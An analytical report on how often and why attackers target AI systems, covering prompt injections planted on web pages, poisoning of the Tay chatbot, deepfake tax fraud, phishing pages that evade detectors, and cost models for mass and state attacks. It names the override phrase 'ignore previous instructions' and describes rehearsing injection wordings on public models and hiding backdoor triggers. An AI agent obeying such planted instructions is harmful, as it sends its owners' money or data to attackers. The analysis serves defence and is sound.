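Palo Alto Networks, Forcepoint and Cloudflare sell security products, and the report from Unit 42, which is part of Palo Alto Networks, recommends several of that company's products. Google also sells security services, but it wants people to trust Gemini, so it has reasons both to emphasise the danger and to play it down. Khodayari and colleagues come mostly from universities and a public research centre. The commercial interest is only a small problem for the basic finding, since anyone can look at a published page, but it is a stronger reason to be cautious about how dangerous these companies say the pages are.

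### Attacks that web scans miss

Common Crawl leaves out most social media, anything behind a login, and the private emails and company documents that an AI assistant may read all day. A scan of public websites would therefore miss a carefully written message that a criminal sends to one company's assistant.

Searching for known phrases misses unfamiliar wording, most languages other than English, and instructions inside images. Unit 42 can detect some text that appears only after a page's code has run, which a static archive may not contain. But without a total for the pages it checked, nobody can calculate a rate from its cases.

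A site can also show the planted instruction only to one company's AI agent and an innocent page to everyone else. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their scans would miss this. The method would resemble Stuxnet's selective trigger, and an attacker who used it would be the one most worth finding. The scans therefore provide good evidence about simple, public attempts but almost none about secret attempts aimed at particular targets.

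### Older attacks

Some attacks succeeded before AI agents became widespread. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations, and users poisoned its training data by feeding it offensive material until it produced racist tweets. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, point out that Microsoft let Tay learn from live tweets without anyone approving the changes.

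The Chinese tax fraud was far more lucrative. Raff and colleagues, citing a 2021 Wall Street Journal article, put the proceeds at $77 million. A government tax office used face recognition to confirm the identity of people submitting invoices. Fraudsters stole people's photographs, turned them into deepfakes, artificial videos that could respond like a live person, and submitted invoices under the stolen identities. Raff and colleagues think that fingerprints or registration in person would have prevented much of the fraud.

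Neither attack required the gradient calculation that researchers use for evasion. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) asked in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* whether anyone outside a laboratory used it. In August 2022 they searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The term "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

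They then examined the records of a security company whose system uses image-recognition models to spot phishing pages, fake websites that trick people into entering their passwords. In July 2022 the system analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and gave uncertain results for 9,174. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that looked like deliberate attempts to fool the models. The tricks were mostly crude. The phishers changed the style of the company's name in 25 cases, blurred the logo in 23 and cropped it in 20. Others stretched the logo or left it out.

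Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't prove none of the 100 phishers used gradients. Their sample is also limited to pages that the system couldn't classify with confidence. If an evasion had worked perfectly, the system would have classified the page as harmless with high confidence, and no analyst would have reviewed it. The study is strong evidence that simple tricks were common in 2022, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones were absent.

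In a 2021 competition, contestants had to alter the code of ten phishing pages so that seven detection models would pass them, without changing how the pages looked. Four teams got every page past every detector. The winners, two scientists from Kaspersky, relied on their knowledge of web pages and made only 320 queries, while another team made 9,982, mostly with automated tools. The winners had planned to copy the detectors and work out the changes on the copies, but that takes many queries, and the rules rewarded making few. Their choice of method therefore reflects the scoring as well as the difficulty of the task.

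The contestants also had an advantage that real attackers often lack, since they could see each detector's rating of how suspicious a page was. Apruzzese and colleagues contrast this with Facebook's defences against spam. Before a model classifies a post's content, Facebook checks for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual activity. A spammer who sends thousands of slightly different pictures to learn how the model classifies them is likely to fail the automation check. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which check was responsible.

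Academic researchers paid little attention to deployed AI systems. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. They found that 63 percent of the papers used images, and only 20 percent included experiments on real machine-learning systems.

Raff and colleagues examined eight cases that others had presented as practical or real-world attacks. Six were, by their own descriptions, academic experiments or weaknesses that outsiders had found and disclosed. These included the trick against Cylance's antivirus model and a printed pattern on a hat that was supposed to defeat face recognition, although wearing it would attract attention. The other two were the Chinese tax fraud and Google's accusation that Microsoft had copied its search results. Raff and colleagues say the Google dispute required no machine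 learning from either side.

However, their review had already excluded attacks that people carried out by hand, such as the one on Tay, which are the kind of simple attack that Apruzzese and colleagues found most often. It is therefore good evidence that technically advanced attacks were rare outside research, but not that attacks in general were rare.

### What has changed since

The table compares seven incidents or groups of incidents, including four of the recent ones.

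| Incident | Attacker | Method | Gain | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Twitter users | Feeding offensive material to a chatbot that learned from it | Amusement or attention | Strong, since the tweets were public |
| Chinese tax fraud, reported in 2021 | Criminals | Deepfakes shown to a face-recognition system | $77 million | Fairly good, from a newspaper report cited by Raff and colleagues |
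| Phishing pages, 2022 | Criminals | Blurred, cropped or altered logos | Stolen passwords, in an unknown number of cases | Good on the method, limited on success |
| Advertisement for glasses, reported in December 2025 | A scam seller | 24 hidden attempts to get an AI reviewer's approval | None known | Good that it was tried, none that it worked |
| Fake betting site, 2026 report | Criminals | Text presenting the site as the trustworthy one | None known | Unit 42 saw the text but reports no victims |
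| PayPal instruction, 2026 report | Unknown owner of two websites | Hidden order to send $5,000 | None known | Unit 42 saw the text, which could be a prank |
| Spa website, 2026 report | Apparently the business or its promoter | Hidden order to write only positive reviews | Free promotion, if it worked | Unit 42 saw the text but reports no effect |

Only the attacks on Tay and the tax office clearly worked, and both are old. The phishing pages at least made the detector return an uncertain result. The evidence from the four recent cases shows what the attackers wanted, but not whether they achieved it. This is partly because a planted instruction stays on a public page where anyone can find it, while evidence that it worked would appear only in the victim's records.

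The 2026 measurements support the main conclusion of Apruzzese and colleagues. Typing "ignore previous instructions" into a web page takes even less work than blurring a logo for a phishing attack. The glasses advertisement is a partial exception, because the seller collected many ways of disguising the message. But the seller was still guessing at which hidden or reworded text might work, and nothing in Unit 42's account suggests that the seller calculated anything from a model's weights.

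Raff and colleagues' conclusion needs further revision. When they wrote, they could find hardly any attacks by people who meant harm and used technical means. By October 2025, public websites contained thousands of planted instructions, and although some of the people who planted them were only experimenting, few were publishing research. Real attacks on AI systems are no longer mainly academic demonstrations, though these studies contain little proof of damage.

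Raff and colleagues also argued that an attacker usually has an easier way to get what they want. For instance, someone who wants to change a patient's diagnosis would find it simpler to edit the medical record than to alter a scan so that a model misreads it. This is still a good argument about scans, but it doesn't work for an AI agent that reads the web, because putting a sentence on a web page is already about the easiest thing an attacker could do.

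Raff and colleagues' argument is weaker on data poisoning. They called it unrealistic for an attacker without inside knowledge, but in the same year Carlini and colleagues showed that an outsider could cheaply get material into training data. Still, no attacks of that kind are known, which supports Raff and colleagues' view.

### What companies report

Surveys of the people who run machine-learning systems could reveal attacks that never become public, but the surveys so far are more informative about how companies feel than about how often anyone attacks them.

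For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed staff at 28 organisations, most of them large and many in fields such as security, health care and government. Only three said they protected their machine-learning systems against adversarial attacks, while 22 said they did not. Asked which attack would harm them most, ten named data poisoning and only two named altered inputs, the attack that most academic papers study. Kumar and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, suspect that publicity about the Tay chatbot made poisoning seem more threatening. One security analyst said he worried mainly about targeted phishing and malware, and that attacks on models looked "futuristic". The study shows how prepared and how worried the organisations were, but does not estimate how many had been attacked.

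In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) anonymously surveyed people who work with machine learning, asking among other things whether anyone had already got round their AI systems. From the 139 responses, they concluded that evasion and data poisoning happen in practice but are less common than ordinary security problems such as stolen access or misused computers. They also cite 15 earlier interviews that found signs of rudimentary attacks.

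That confirms that unpublicised attacks exist, but a rate from this sample would not apply to companies in general. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and online communities. Several people declined because they had never come across the subject or thought it irrelevant to their work, which would make attacks look more common than they are. One declined for confidentiality reasons, which might make attacks look less common. Of the 139, 56 said their organisations were only starting to develop models or were still getting them into production, so attackers had had little opportunity to target them.

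Participants could also report only the attacks they had noticed and understood. Grosse and colleagues found that many confused attacks with ordinary failures. A company whose fraud model misses a fraudulent payment may blame a normal error, just as engineers using software altered by fast16 could blame the software. Fewer than three in ten participants said they knew much about attacks on machine learning, so some may have experienced one without recognising it.

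The true rate matters to companies because protection has a price. Models that developers have trained to resist evasion usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Raff and colleagues work out when the exchange is worthwhile. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model resistant. If every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and all mistakes cost the same, the resistant model is better only when

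z < A · p

If a model is right 95 percent of the time and 1 percent of its inputs are attacks, protection can raise its overall accuracy by at most 0.95 percentage points. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, the most it can add is less than a hundredth of a point. Training costs would reduce the benefit further. A company that doesn't know how often its model is attacked can't tell whether it should pay for the protection, though it may still want it if one successful attack would cost far more than an ordinary mistake.

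Companies' low concern may also have been reasonable at the time. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) suggests that practitioners worried little because they gave outsiders little access to their models. If so, their answers are a poor guide to how worried they would be about an AI agent that reads any page on the internet.

Attacks on AI systems seem to have been much rarer than the research firm Gartner expected. In 2020, as quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues, Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30 percent of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples (inputs altered for evasion). No complete count of cyberattacks exists to test this prediction, and the AI Incident Database can't provide one because it collects AI failures of every kind. But if the prediction had been right, security companies would have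 met such attacks constantly. In July 2022 an employee of the security company Sophos said that adversarial examples were not its main concern. The head of Sophos's AI team asked why anyone should prioritize them when so many attacks of more common kinds already got past detection.

The forecast also circulates in a narrower version, as 30 percent of "AI cyberattacks", which is much harder to prove wrong. If the phrase means attacks on AI systems, poisoning, theft and evasion cover most of the methods known in 2020, so the prediction could have come true with only a handful of attacks worldwide.

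## When does attacking a model pay, and how does wider deployment change the answer?

Criminals may have ignored poisoned training data and adversarial examples because there was little money in them. A method can work in a laboratory and still cost more than it brings in. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) makes this argument about ordinary computer crime. It tries to explain why most internet users come to no harm each year even though many would be easy to attack. Knowing a dog's name would occasionally open its owner's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts they opened would be worth. An attacker who targets everybody has to make a profit on average, counting failed attempts.

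### Attacking everyone or choosing a target

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) sorts attacks by how their costs grow with the number of targets. Sending twice as many spam emails costs hardly any more, so a spammer can afford to write to everybody. An attacker who researches victims and writes them personal messages has to repeat that work for each one.

One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and brought in $2,800. Suppose this just covered the spammer's costs. For the same $2,800, a targeted attacker who spends an hour on each person, valued at the minimum wage, can approach 386 people. To match the spammer, who made less than a thousandth of a cent per email, she has to average about $7.25 per person.

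Personal messages do work better. In an experiment that Herley cites, 16 percent of people fell for a general phishing email and 72 percent for a personalised one, or 4.5 times as many. But for the spam campaign, an improvement of that size would be worth less than three thousandths of a cent per email, so a computer would have to do all the personalising. To match a mass attacker who spends the same amount, the targeted attacker needs

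Yₜ / Yₘ ≥ (Nₘ / Nₜ) · (Vₘ / Vₜ)

Here Y is the share of attempts that succeed, N is the number of people attacked and V is the average gain from a success, with t for the targeted attacker and m for the mass attacker. If the mass attacker reaches 10,000 times as many people, and each of the targeted attacker's victims is worth 1,000 times as much, the targeted attacker needs ten times the success rate to gain as much overall.

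The attacker therefore needs a few victims who are worth far more than the rest, and a way to identify them. Wealth is concentrated enough to suit her, since fewer than 2 percent of Americans have more than the average. Among machine-learning systems, a bank's fraud model is a similar target, because anyone can guess how much money depends on it. The Chinese tax office's face-recognition system was another. A small shop's customer-service chatbot is usually worth little to a thief, and an outsider can't easily tell which ones are exceptions.

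Attackers have difficulty telling good targets from bad ones. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, considers an attacker who needs one attempt in 20 to pay off, in a population where one person in 10,000 is worth attacking. The attacker has to find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among the worthwhile victims as among everyone else. Doctors rarely have a test that good, even with decades of data. The mammogram figures Herley quotes give a ratio of about 14.

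Planting instructions on a web page largely avoids this problem. The attacker doesn't need to know which of the AI agents reading the page can make payments, because the ones that can't will fail to carry out the instructions. He loses almost nothing with each failure, whereas a targeted attacker loses the time he spends on fruitless research.

### Why a known weakness can stay unused

Attackers may delay a new attack even when it would be profitable. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) found that web attackers were making wide use of only about 100 of the roughly 50,000 software weaknesses listed in public databases. It argues that an exploit, a working method of attacking a particular weakness, is expensive to build but almost free to keep running. An attacker whose old exploit still brings in money therefore has little reason to pay for another.

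Such an attacker cares about the extra income a new exploit would bring. Two weaknesses in the same version of a program give access to the same computers, so a second exploit adds nothing until the owners have fixed the first weakness. A weakness in a different version gives access to new computers and may be worth the expense. Allodi and colleagues therefore predicted that mass attackers would use one exploit per software version and be slow to replace it.

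They tested the prediction on records from Symantec's security software, which covered more than a million computers for up to three years. They checked whether the second of two attacks on similar computers used the same weakness as the first. A new weakness became more likely than the same one only when the attacks were about 800 days apart. Even at 1,000 days, about a fifth of the pairs used the same exploit. An earlier version of the study, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), also estimated that attackers used an exploit for about two years before replacing it.

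Another possible explanation is that very few people can write a good exploit, and they are busy. Allodi and colleagues think the crowded black market in exploits counts against that, but they can't rule it out. The records also come from one security company and date from 2013 or earlier, and attackers may well move faster now. Even so, the finding makes it much less reassuring when a weakness that researchers have published goes unexploited for a long time. A gang that makes enough money from stolen passwords could ignore a flaw in AI agents for years, then exploit it when the passwords stop making money.

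In the data, attackers used two weaknesses in the same version of Internet Explorer, Microsoft's old web browser, where the theory predicted only one. The code for one exploit was a rearranged copy of the other, so the second took almost no extra work. This exception may be more relevant to AI than the rule, because planted instructions for AI agents are also easy to vary, and an attacker can reword a sentence in a few seconds.

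### The break-even number

A simple formula puts these costs together:

expected profit = N(pv − c) − F

An attacker spends F developing an attack and c on each of the N systems it reaches. The attack works on each system with probability p and gains the attacker v when it does. The expected gains cover the costs once N reaches F / (pv − c), provided that pv is greater than c. If pv is less than c, reaching more systems increases the expected loss.

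Suppose a gang spends $200,000 on an attack that makes AI shopping agents buy gift cards for it. All the figures are invented. The attack works on one agent in a hundred, each success brings in $50, and each attempt costs one cent. The gang then earns an average of 49 cents per attempt, so it has to reach about 408,000 agents to break even. If the attack works on one agent in 20, the gang needs to reach only about 80,000.

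If the gang reaches 10,000 agents a day, it breaks even after 41 days in the first case and 8 days in the second. If the agents' maker blocks the attack after a week, the gang has reached 70,000 agents and loses about $166,000 in the first case or $26,000 in the second. The table shows the effect of changing one figure at a time from the first case.

| Change to the first case | Break-even number | Time at 10,000 a day |
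|---|---|---|
| None | 408,000 | 41 days |
| 5 percent of agents obey | 80,000 | 8 days |
| Development costs $20,000 | 41,000 | 4 days |
| Each success brings in $500 | 40,000 | 4 days |
| Each success brings in $5 | 5,000,000 | 500 days |

If AI helps the gang develop the attack for a tenth of the price, as it could, a fix within a week no longer protects anyone. Cutting the gain to a tenth hurts the gang more than a tenfold rise in development costs would, because the one cent spent on each attempt then takes a fifth of its earnings. A bank that recovers nine-tenths of the stolen money may therefore do more good than a software company that makes attacks on its product ten times as expensive to develop.

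The gang could also attack faster. At 100,000 agents a day, it would break even in about four days, or in less than one if 5 percent of them obeyed. But more attempts make it more likely that somebody will notice, and as Herley points out, a successful mass attack attracts competitors as well as defenders. Thieves who steal the same kind of account in bulk drive down its price.

Most of the planted instructions that researchers have found on web pages cost almost nothing to develop. With F near zero, a single success can cover the cost. This is probably why people were already trying such attacks when models followed the instructions in only one or two percent of tests, and why so few had put serious work into them.

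### What a state has to gain

A state that wants to corrupt one system can't spread its costs over 408,000 targets, but it doesn't have to. If it spends $20 million for a 20 percent chance of success, it needs a benefit worth more than

$20 million / 0.2 = $100 million

The benefit can be military rather than financial. A navy might pay that much to keep its submarines hidden for the first week of a war, since quieter submarines could cost several times as much. A fix within a week of discovery matters less to an attacker who expects to go undetected until the war starts.

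Even if the benefit is worth more than $100 million, the attack may not be the best choice. Suppose the same navy could bribe an officer for $5 million, with a 15 percent chance of getting the same benefit. Tampering with the model raises the chance by five percentage points and costs $15 million more, so it is the better choice only if the benefit is worth more than $300 million. The threshold is three times as high because a cheaper method is available, even though the attack on the model is no harder.

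A criminal gang can make the same calculation for an attack on a bank's fraud model, but it needs the benefit to be money, and it has to survive losing the whole $20 million four times in five. Governments can absorb such losses, and have done so on many weapons that never worked. Gangs are more likely to attempt targeted attacks that cost thousands of dollars than ones that cost millions.

### How many systems are there to attack?

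A mass attacker needs enough systems within reach, and the number is growing quickly. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which charts the U.S. Census Bureau's business survey, shows that 17.3 percent of American businesses used AI in early November 2025 and 24.6 percent around the end of September 2026. This growth was slightly faster than businesses expected. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that in surveys from December to early May, between 20 and 23 percent thought they would be using AI within six months.

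Other figures are much higher because they count different businesses. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) says that more than half of all businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. But that figure, 55.9 percent, covers only businesses whose payments appear in the data of Ramp, a financial software company, as Benaich (2026) explains in *AI adoption in 2026*. He also cites a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, which found regular AI use in nearly nine out of ten organisations. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, so the survey is weak evidence of how many small businesses use AI.

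Large companies use AI more than small ones. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) cites Census figures, charted in November, that show 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees using AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18 percent of firms use AI, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees. The Bureau widened its question in November 2025 to cover any use of AI in the business, so comparisons with earlier years would exaggerate the growth.

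None of these figures measures how many systems could lose someone money. A business that uses a chatbot to polish its letters adds nothing to N in the gift-card attack. Asianet Newsable's *AI Adoption Among Rural Small Business Owners Surges to 80 Percent* reports a Goldman Sachs survey of small-business owners who had been through the bank's training programme, in which only 18 percent of those who used AI used agents. If the same share of AI-using businesses in the Census survey used agents, about 44,000 of every million businesses would have one. At a 5 percent success rate, the gang would have to reach one agent at every such business in a country with 1.8 million businesses to break even. At 1 percent, the country would need to have more than nine million businesses.

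This is a rough estimate from two surveys that don't match, and it leaves out private individuals and companies that run hundreds of agents. But it suggests that a mass attack on agents, which would have been hopeless a couple of years ago, is becoming feasible.

Agents are also spreading unevenly. Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* cites a McKinsey survey in which 40 percent of respondents at the largest organisations said their organisation was scaling up agents, up from 27 percent a year before. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent. An agent at a large company probably has access to more money and data, which gives a targeted attacker the few valuable victims she needs, but the company is also more likely to employ people who check what the agent does.

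### One model behind many products

The number of separate businesses matters less if they all use the same model. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 86 percent of the owners who used AI relied on chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Just over half used AI features inside software they already had, and some of those features presumably run on the same few models.

*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) notes that mass attacks on a given target, such as those by computer worms, typically all fail or all succeed. The attempts are identical, so a defence that stops one stops them all. A single attack that reaches many products sharing a model should behave similarly. In the gift-card example, a 1 percent success rate could mean either that one agent in a hundred obeys whatever the wording, or that one wording in a hundred works on nearly every agent.

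In the second case, the gang can buy an ordinary subscription, try about a hundred wordings in private and send out only the one that works. Its success rate then rises from 1 percent to close to 100 percent, so it needs to reach only about 4,000 agents.

Success on shared models is probably somewhere between the two. Each product gives the model different instructions, tools and permissions, which change how it behaves. In tests by Khodayari and colleagues, even the format in which a model received a web page made a difference. So an attack that works on the public chatbot may fail in an accounting program that uses the same model.

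Rehearsal should help targeted attackers too. Lohn considers an attacker who has to get past several defences in turn and learns from each failure, but risks discovery each time. With five defences that each take 20 tries on average to beat, and a 5 percent risk of discovery per failure, the attacker has less than a 1 percent chance of getting through unnoticed. Someone who can practise on the public version of the model makes most of those failures where the victim isn't watching.

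Providers may notice attackers practising on their models. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, argue that the repeated queries behind evasion attacks look very different from normal use, and that fairly simple checks can catch them. Such checks should help protect image classifiers, where an attacker may need thousands of nearly identical queries. An attacker who tries a hundred wordings of a shopping request would be much harder to distinguish from a customer who keeps rephrasing one.

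### Fixing every customer's system at once

Shared models have an advantage for defenders as well. Owners of ordinary software install updates at their own pace, and Allodi and colleagues cite evidence that it can take more than six months before 90 percent of vulnerable computers have the fix. If updates spread at that rate, half the computers are still open after nearly two months. The provider of a hosted model can change it for every customer on the same day, so the gang's market can disappear overnight. (A company that has downloaded a model and runs it on its own machines has to install the fix itself.)

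How much this helps depends on what the fix covers. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020), which draws on an examination of a Microsoft machine-learning product with millions of users, reports that developers can often stop a particular trick by retraining the model on examples of it, but that attackers then adapt. If blocking one wording forces the gang to spend another $200,000, a weekly fix ruins the gang. If the gang can find a new wording for $2,000, it breaks even after about 4,100 agents, which takes less than half a day at the original rate. The Internet Explorer attackers were in a similar position.

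Adding independent checks is a sturdier defence. In Lohn's model, if each of n checks fails with probability q, the chance that at least one of N independent attempts gets past them all is

L = 1 − (1 − qⁿ)ᴺ

Weak checks can give strong protection when combined. If an attack must get past ten checks that each fail 43 percent of the time, five attempts have about a 0.1 percent chance of producing a success. If attackers made a million times as many attempts, the defender would need 17 more such checks to keep the risk from rising above that level.

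Few AI agents have 27 separate safeguards, but even one makes a mass attack less profitable. If a shopping agent's maker adds a check that lets through 43 percent of attacks, the gang's success rate falls from 1 to 0.43 percent, and its break-even number rises from 408,000 to about 976,000. The check has to fail for different reasons than the agent does. A second AI model that reads the same page may fail on the same false text, especially if it is a copy of the first, while a fixed spending limit applies whatever the page contains.

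Quick fixes matter much less to a state with a hidden backdoor, because an attack that nobody has noticed won't be fixed. Central control therefore hurts conspicuous mass attackers most, but it also gives states a new reason to break into the provider. Tampering there could reach a customer whose own computers are closely guarded. It could also reach every other customer, so the state would need a trigger that activates the backdoor only for chosen targets to keep it hidden.

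### Turning access into money

Gaining control of a system is often the easy part of computer crime. In his later paper, Herley points out that banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves recruit money mules, who accept the stolen money and send it on in a form that nobody can take back. A mule is good for only one or two transfers, so mules are scarcer than passwords. Herley thinks this is why stolen bank passwords have sold for a tiny fraction of the money in the accounts.

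Computers themselves have been worth even less. Herley cites a market in which criminals paid between $100 and $180 for control of a thousand machines, or at most 18 cents each. Suppose an attacker tricks an AI agent into running a program that gives him control of its owner's computer. At 18 cents a machine and a 5 percent success rate, each attempt earns 0.9 cents on average and costs one cent, so he loses money however many agents he reaches. The prices are old, and a computer at a hospital or a bank is worth far more than 18 cents. But identifying those machines and working out what to do with them takes effort for each victim.

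An agent that can make payments removes part of the difficulty, because it sends the money itself. The attacker may still lose a card payment if the bank reverses it within days, but cryptocurrency or a gift-card code usually can't be recovered. Raff and colleagues make a similar point about a model that wrongly approves a loan. An honest borrower may return the money, or a court can order them to, but a fraudster may already have moved it to a country that won't cooperate.

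Agent designers can influence this more easily than they can make models immune to trickery. If the shopping agent needed a person's approval for anything over $20, the gang's break-even number would rise from 408,000 to more than a million. But the rule would annoy customers, and companies competing to offer convenient agents may be tempted to set the limit high.

A shop that uses hidden text to get AI assistants to recommend it makes its money through ordinary sales. Unlike a thief, it doesn't need mules to move the money, and banks won't reverse the payments. This may be one reason promotional instructions were so much more common than attempted theft in the web scans.

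### The comparison with ransomware

Ransomware, which locks a victim's files so that an attacker can demand payment for the key, shows that a method of attack can exist for decades before criminals have a convenient way to collect the money. In 1989, a program distributed on floppy disks scrambled the names of victims' files and displayed instructions to send $189 to a post office box in Panama. In 1996, the cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung described how an attacker could encrypt files so that only the attacker could unlock them. Ransomware became a big business only around 2013, when the criminals behind a program called CryptoLocker collected payments in Bitcoin and prepaid vouchers.

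Herley's own paper shows the risk of relying too heavily on economic arguments like this. It mentions ransomware in only one sentence, as another option that works best against people without good backups. He was right that it was hard to make money from ordinary computers with the methods criminals had been using. But victims proved willing to pay a lot to recover files that nobody else would have bought.

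Many people know how to plant instructions that AI agents sometimes follow, but like ransomware operators before Bitcoin, they lack a dependable way to collect money. If agents come to hold cryptocurrency or make instant payments without approval, attackers may quickly gain one, and the number of attacks could rise even if attackers become no more skilled.

The comparison with ransomware is weaker in other respects. A ransomware victim chooses to pay, so the bank has nothing to reverse, whereas the owner of a hijacked agent never agreed to the payment and will complain as soon as she sees it. Ransomware also attacks computers that thousands of people look after, some of them badly, while a provider can protect all its agents together. And besides cryptocurrency, ransomware needed strong encryption and a supply of computers to infect.

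Extortion fits badly with secret sabotage, too, because the attacker has to tell the victim. If someone altered a company's model weights, the company could load a clean copy, just as it would restore files from a backup. A gang's claim to have poisoned the training data might be more frightening, because the company might have no quick way to check it, and retraining a large model is expensive. The gang could make this claim without poisoning anything, although a company that suspected a bluff would presumably ask for proof.

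Ransomware gangs first infected anyone they could, then later targeted hospitals, manufacturers and other large organisations that could pay millions. This agrees with Herley's point that spending effort on each victim is profitable only where the value is concentrated. If attacks on AI systems follow the same course, criminals will start with low-effort attacks on many agents and move to careful, targeted ones once they know which companies are worth the effort.

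### Cheaper ways to get the same thing

An attacker who wants money or information has no particular reason to attack a model. Evtimov and colleagues found that simple attacks on the product they studied were more likely than carefully calculated evasion, and just as hard to defend against. Many of the weaknesses they found were in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. They recommend that developers weigh what an attacker could gain from each method against the resources it would require.

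Eykholt and colleagues apply this test to a published attack on a hospital's security system. The hospital uses a model to detect staff who open patient records without a good reason. To evade it, a doctor or nurse first opens a set of other records, chosen so that the model doesn't flag the one they want. When the attacker knew only 30 percent of the week's accesses, the method still hid the target access 70 percent of the time. But 30 percent of a week was nearly 25,000 accesses, and a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of about 140. The attacker would also need detailed access to the model. Someone with that much access probably works in the hospital's IT department and could bypass the model.

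Phishing and stolen passwords are the usual alternatives to attacking a model. A criminal can buy an accountant's password for very little and can often use it to approve a payment directly. These methods limit what he would sensibly spend to fool a model. A gang that already makes money from phishing would also have to give up some of that income while it learned to attack models.

That ceiling rises when a company gives the accountant's work to an AI agent. There may no longer be a person to phish, but the agent reads messages from strangers all day. A fake invoice containing an instruction for the agent can then replace the phishing email, at about the same cost. The attack may even work better, because the attacker can test his message on the agent's model beforehand, which he couldn't do with the accountant.

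Stolen passwords and attacks on models can also be used together. A thief with 10,000 stolen card numbers has to get his purchases past the bank's fraud model. If the model stops 95 percent of them and a new trick lowers that to 90 percent, twice as many purchases go through, and each stolen card is worth about twice as much. He could sell the trick to other thieves, but each sale would make the bank more likely to notice it. A criminal with no political motive therefore has good reason to run a small attack on a single bank, using the trick sparingly and keeping it secret.

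## Do disclosure and reporting bring attacks forward, or only make them visible?

A thief with a secret trick for getting past a bank's fraud model can use it until the bank notices. If a researcher finds the same trick and publishes it, other thieves can copy it, but the bank can also block it. Security researchers have argued for decades about whether publication does more harm than good. They have mostly argued about ordinary software, where the evidence is much better than for machine-learning systems.

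### What happens when a software flaw becomes public

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the public knows about it. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) searched for zero-day attacks in records from 11 million computers that ran Symantec's security software. For flaws that had since become public, they collected the malicious files that exploited each one and checked when those files first appeared in these records.

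A study of 11 million computers found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously identified as zero-days. Attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, and the longest lasted about 30 months. For 15 of the 18 flaws, the malicious files had reached no more than 102 of the computers by then. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

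Part of this rise may be due to a change in what Bilge and Dumitras counted. They counted downloads of the malicious files before disclosure and antivirus detections afterwards. That change could easily explain a doubling, but hardly a 100,000-fold rise. Their method also missed 24 zero-days that Symantec's analysts already knew about, in some cases perhaps because the attackers had chosen so few targets.

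One of the 18 was a Windows flaw that Stuxnet exploited. Another piece of malware had been using it for more than two years before the flaw became public in July 2010, so Stuxnet's makers were not the only ones who knew about it.

The prospect of disclosure can also hurry attackers who already have a zero-day. In 2011, the attackers who broke into the security company RSA sent their malicious file to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw became public, apparently to get as much use from the flaw as they could.

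### How fast attackers move now

Recent measurements of the gap between disclosure and attack vary widely. The security company Rapid7 found that 71 percent of the exploitation it tracked in the third quarter of 2026 began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). CrowdStrike found that attackers exploited 91 percent of flaws with published, working attack code within 48 hours, and in one case within 35 minutes (Lagonsin, 2026, *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes*). But *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) gives a median gap of 80 days for the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025.

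The companies probably count different flaws. Garrity's list of 495 is broad, and a third of its flaws are in software for running websites, such as WordPress plugins. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports Google's finding that only 0.23 percent of the flaws disclosed in 2026 were known to have been attacked by August. CrowdStrike's 91 percent therefore probably covers only flaws that attackers went on to use.

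Many attacks start too early for disclosure to have caused them. Google found that the average time from a fix to the first attack was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. By 2025 it was about minus seven days, meaning the attack came before the fix, as Kutscher (2026) reports in *M-Trends 2026*. However, a few very long zero-day attacks can pull an average below zero. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) covers 884 flaws for which the first evidence of an attack appeared in 2025. Attackers had exploited 29 percent of them by the day each one entered the public CVE list, the standard catalogue of software flaws. The first known attacks on the other 71 percent came later, but this doesn't prove that disclosure caused them, and the CVE date is only an approximate date of disclosure.

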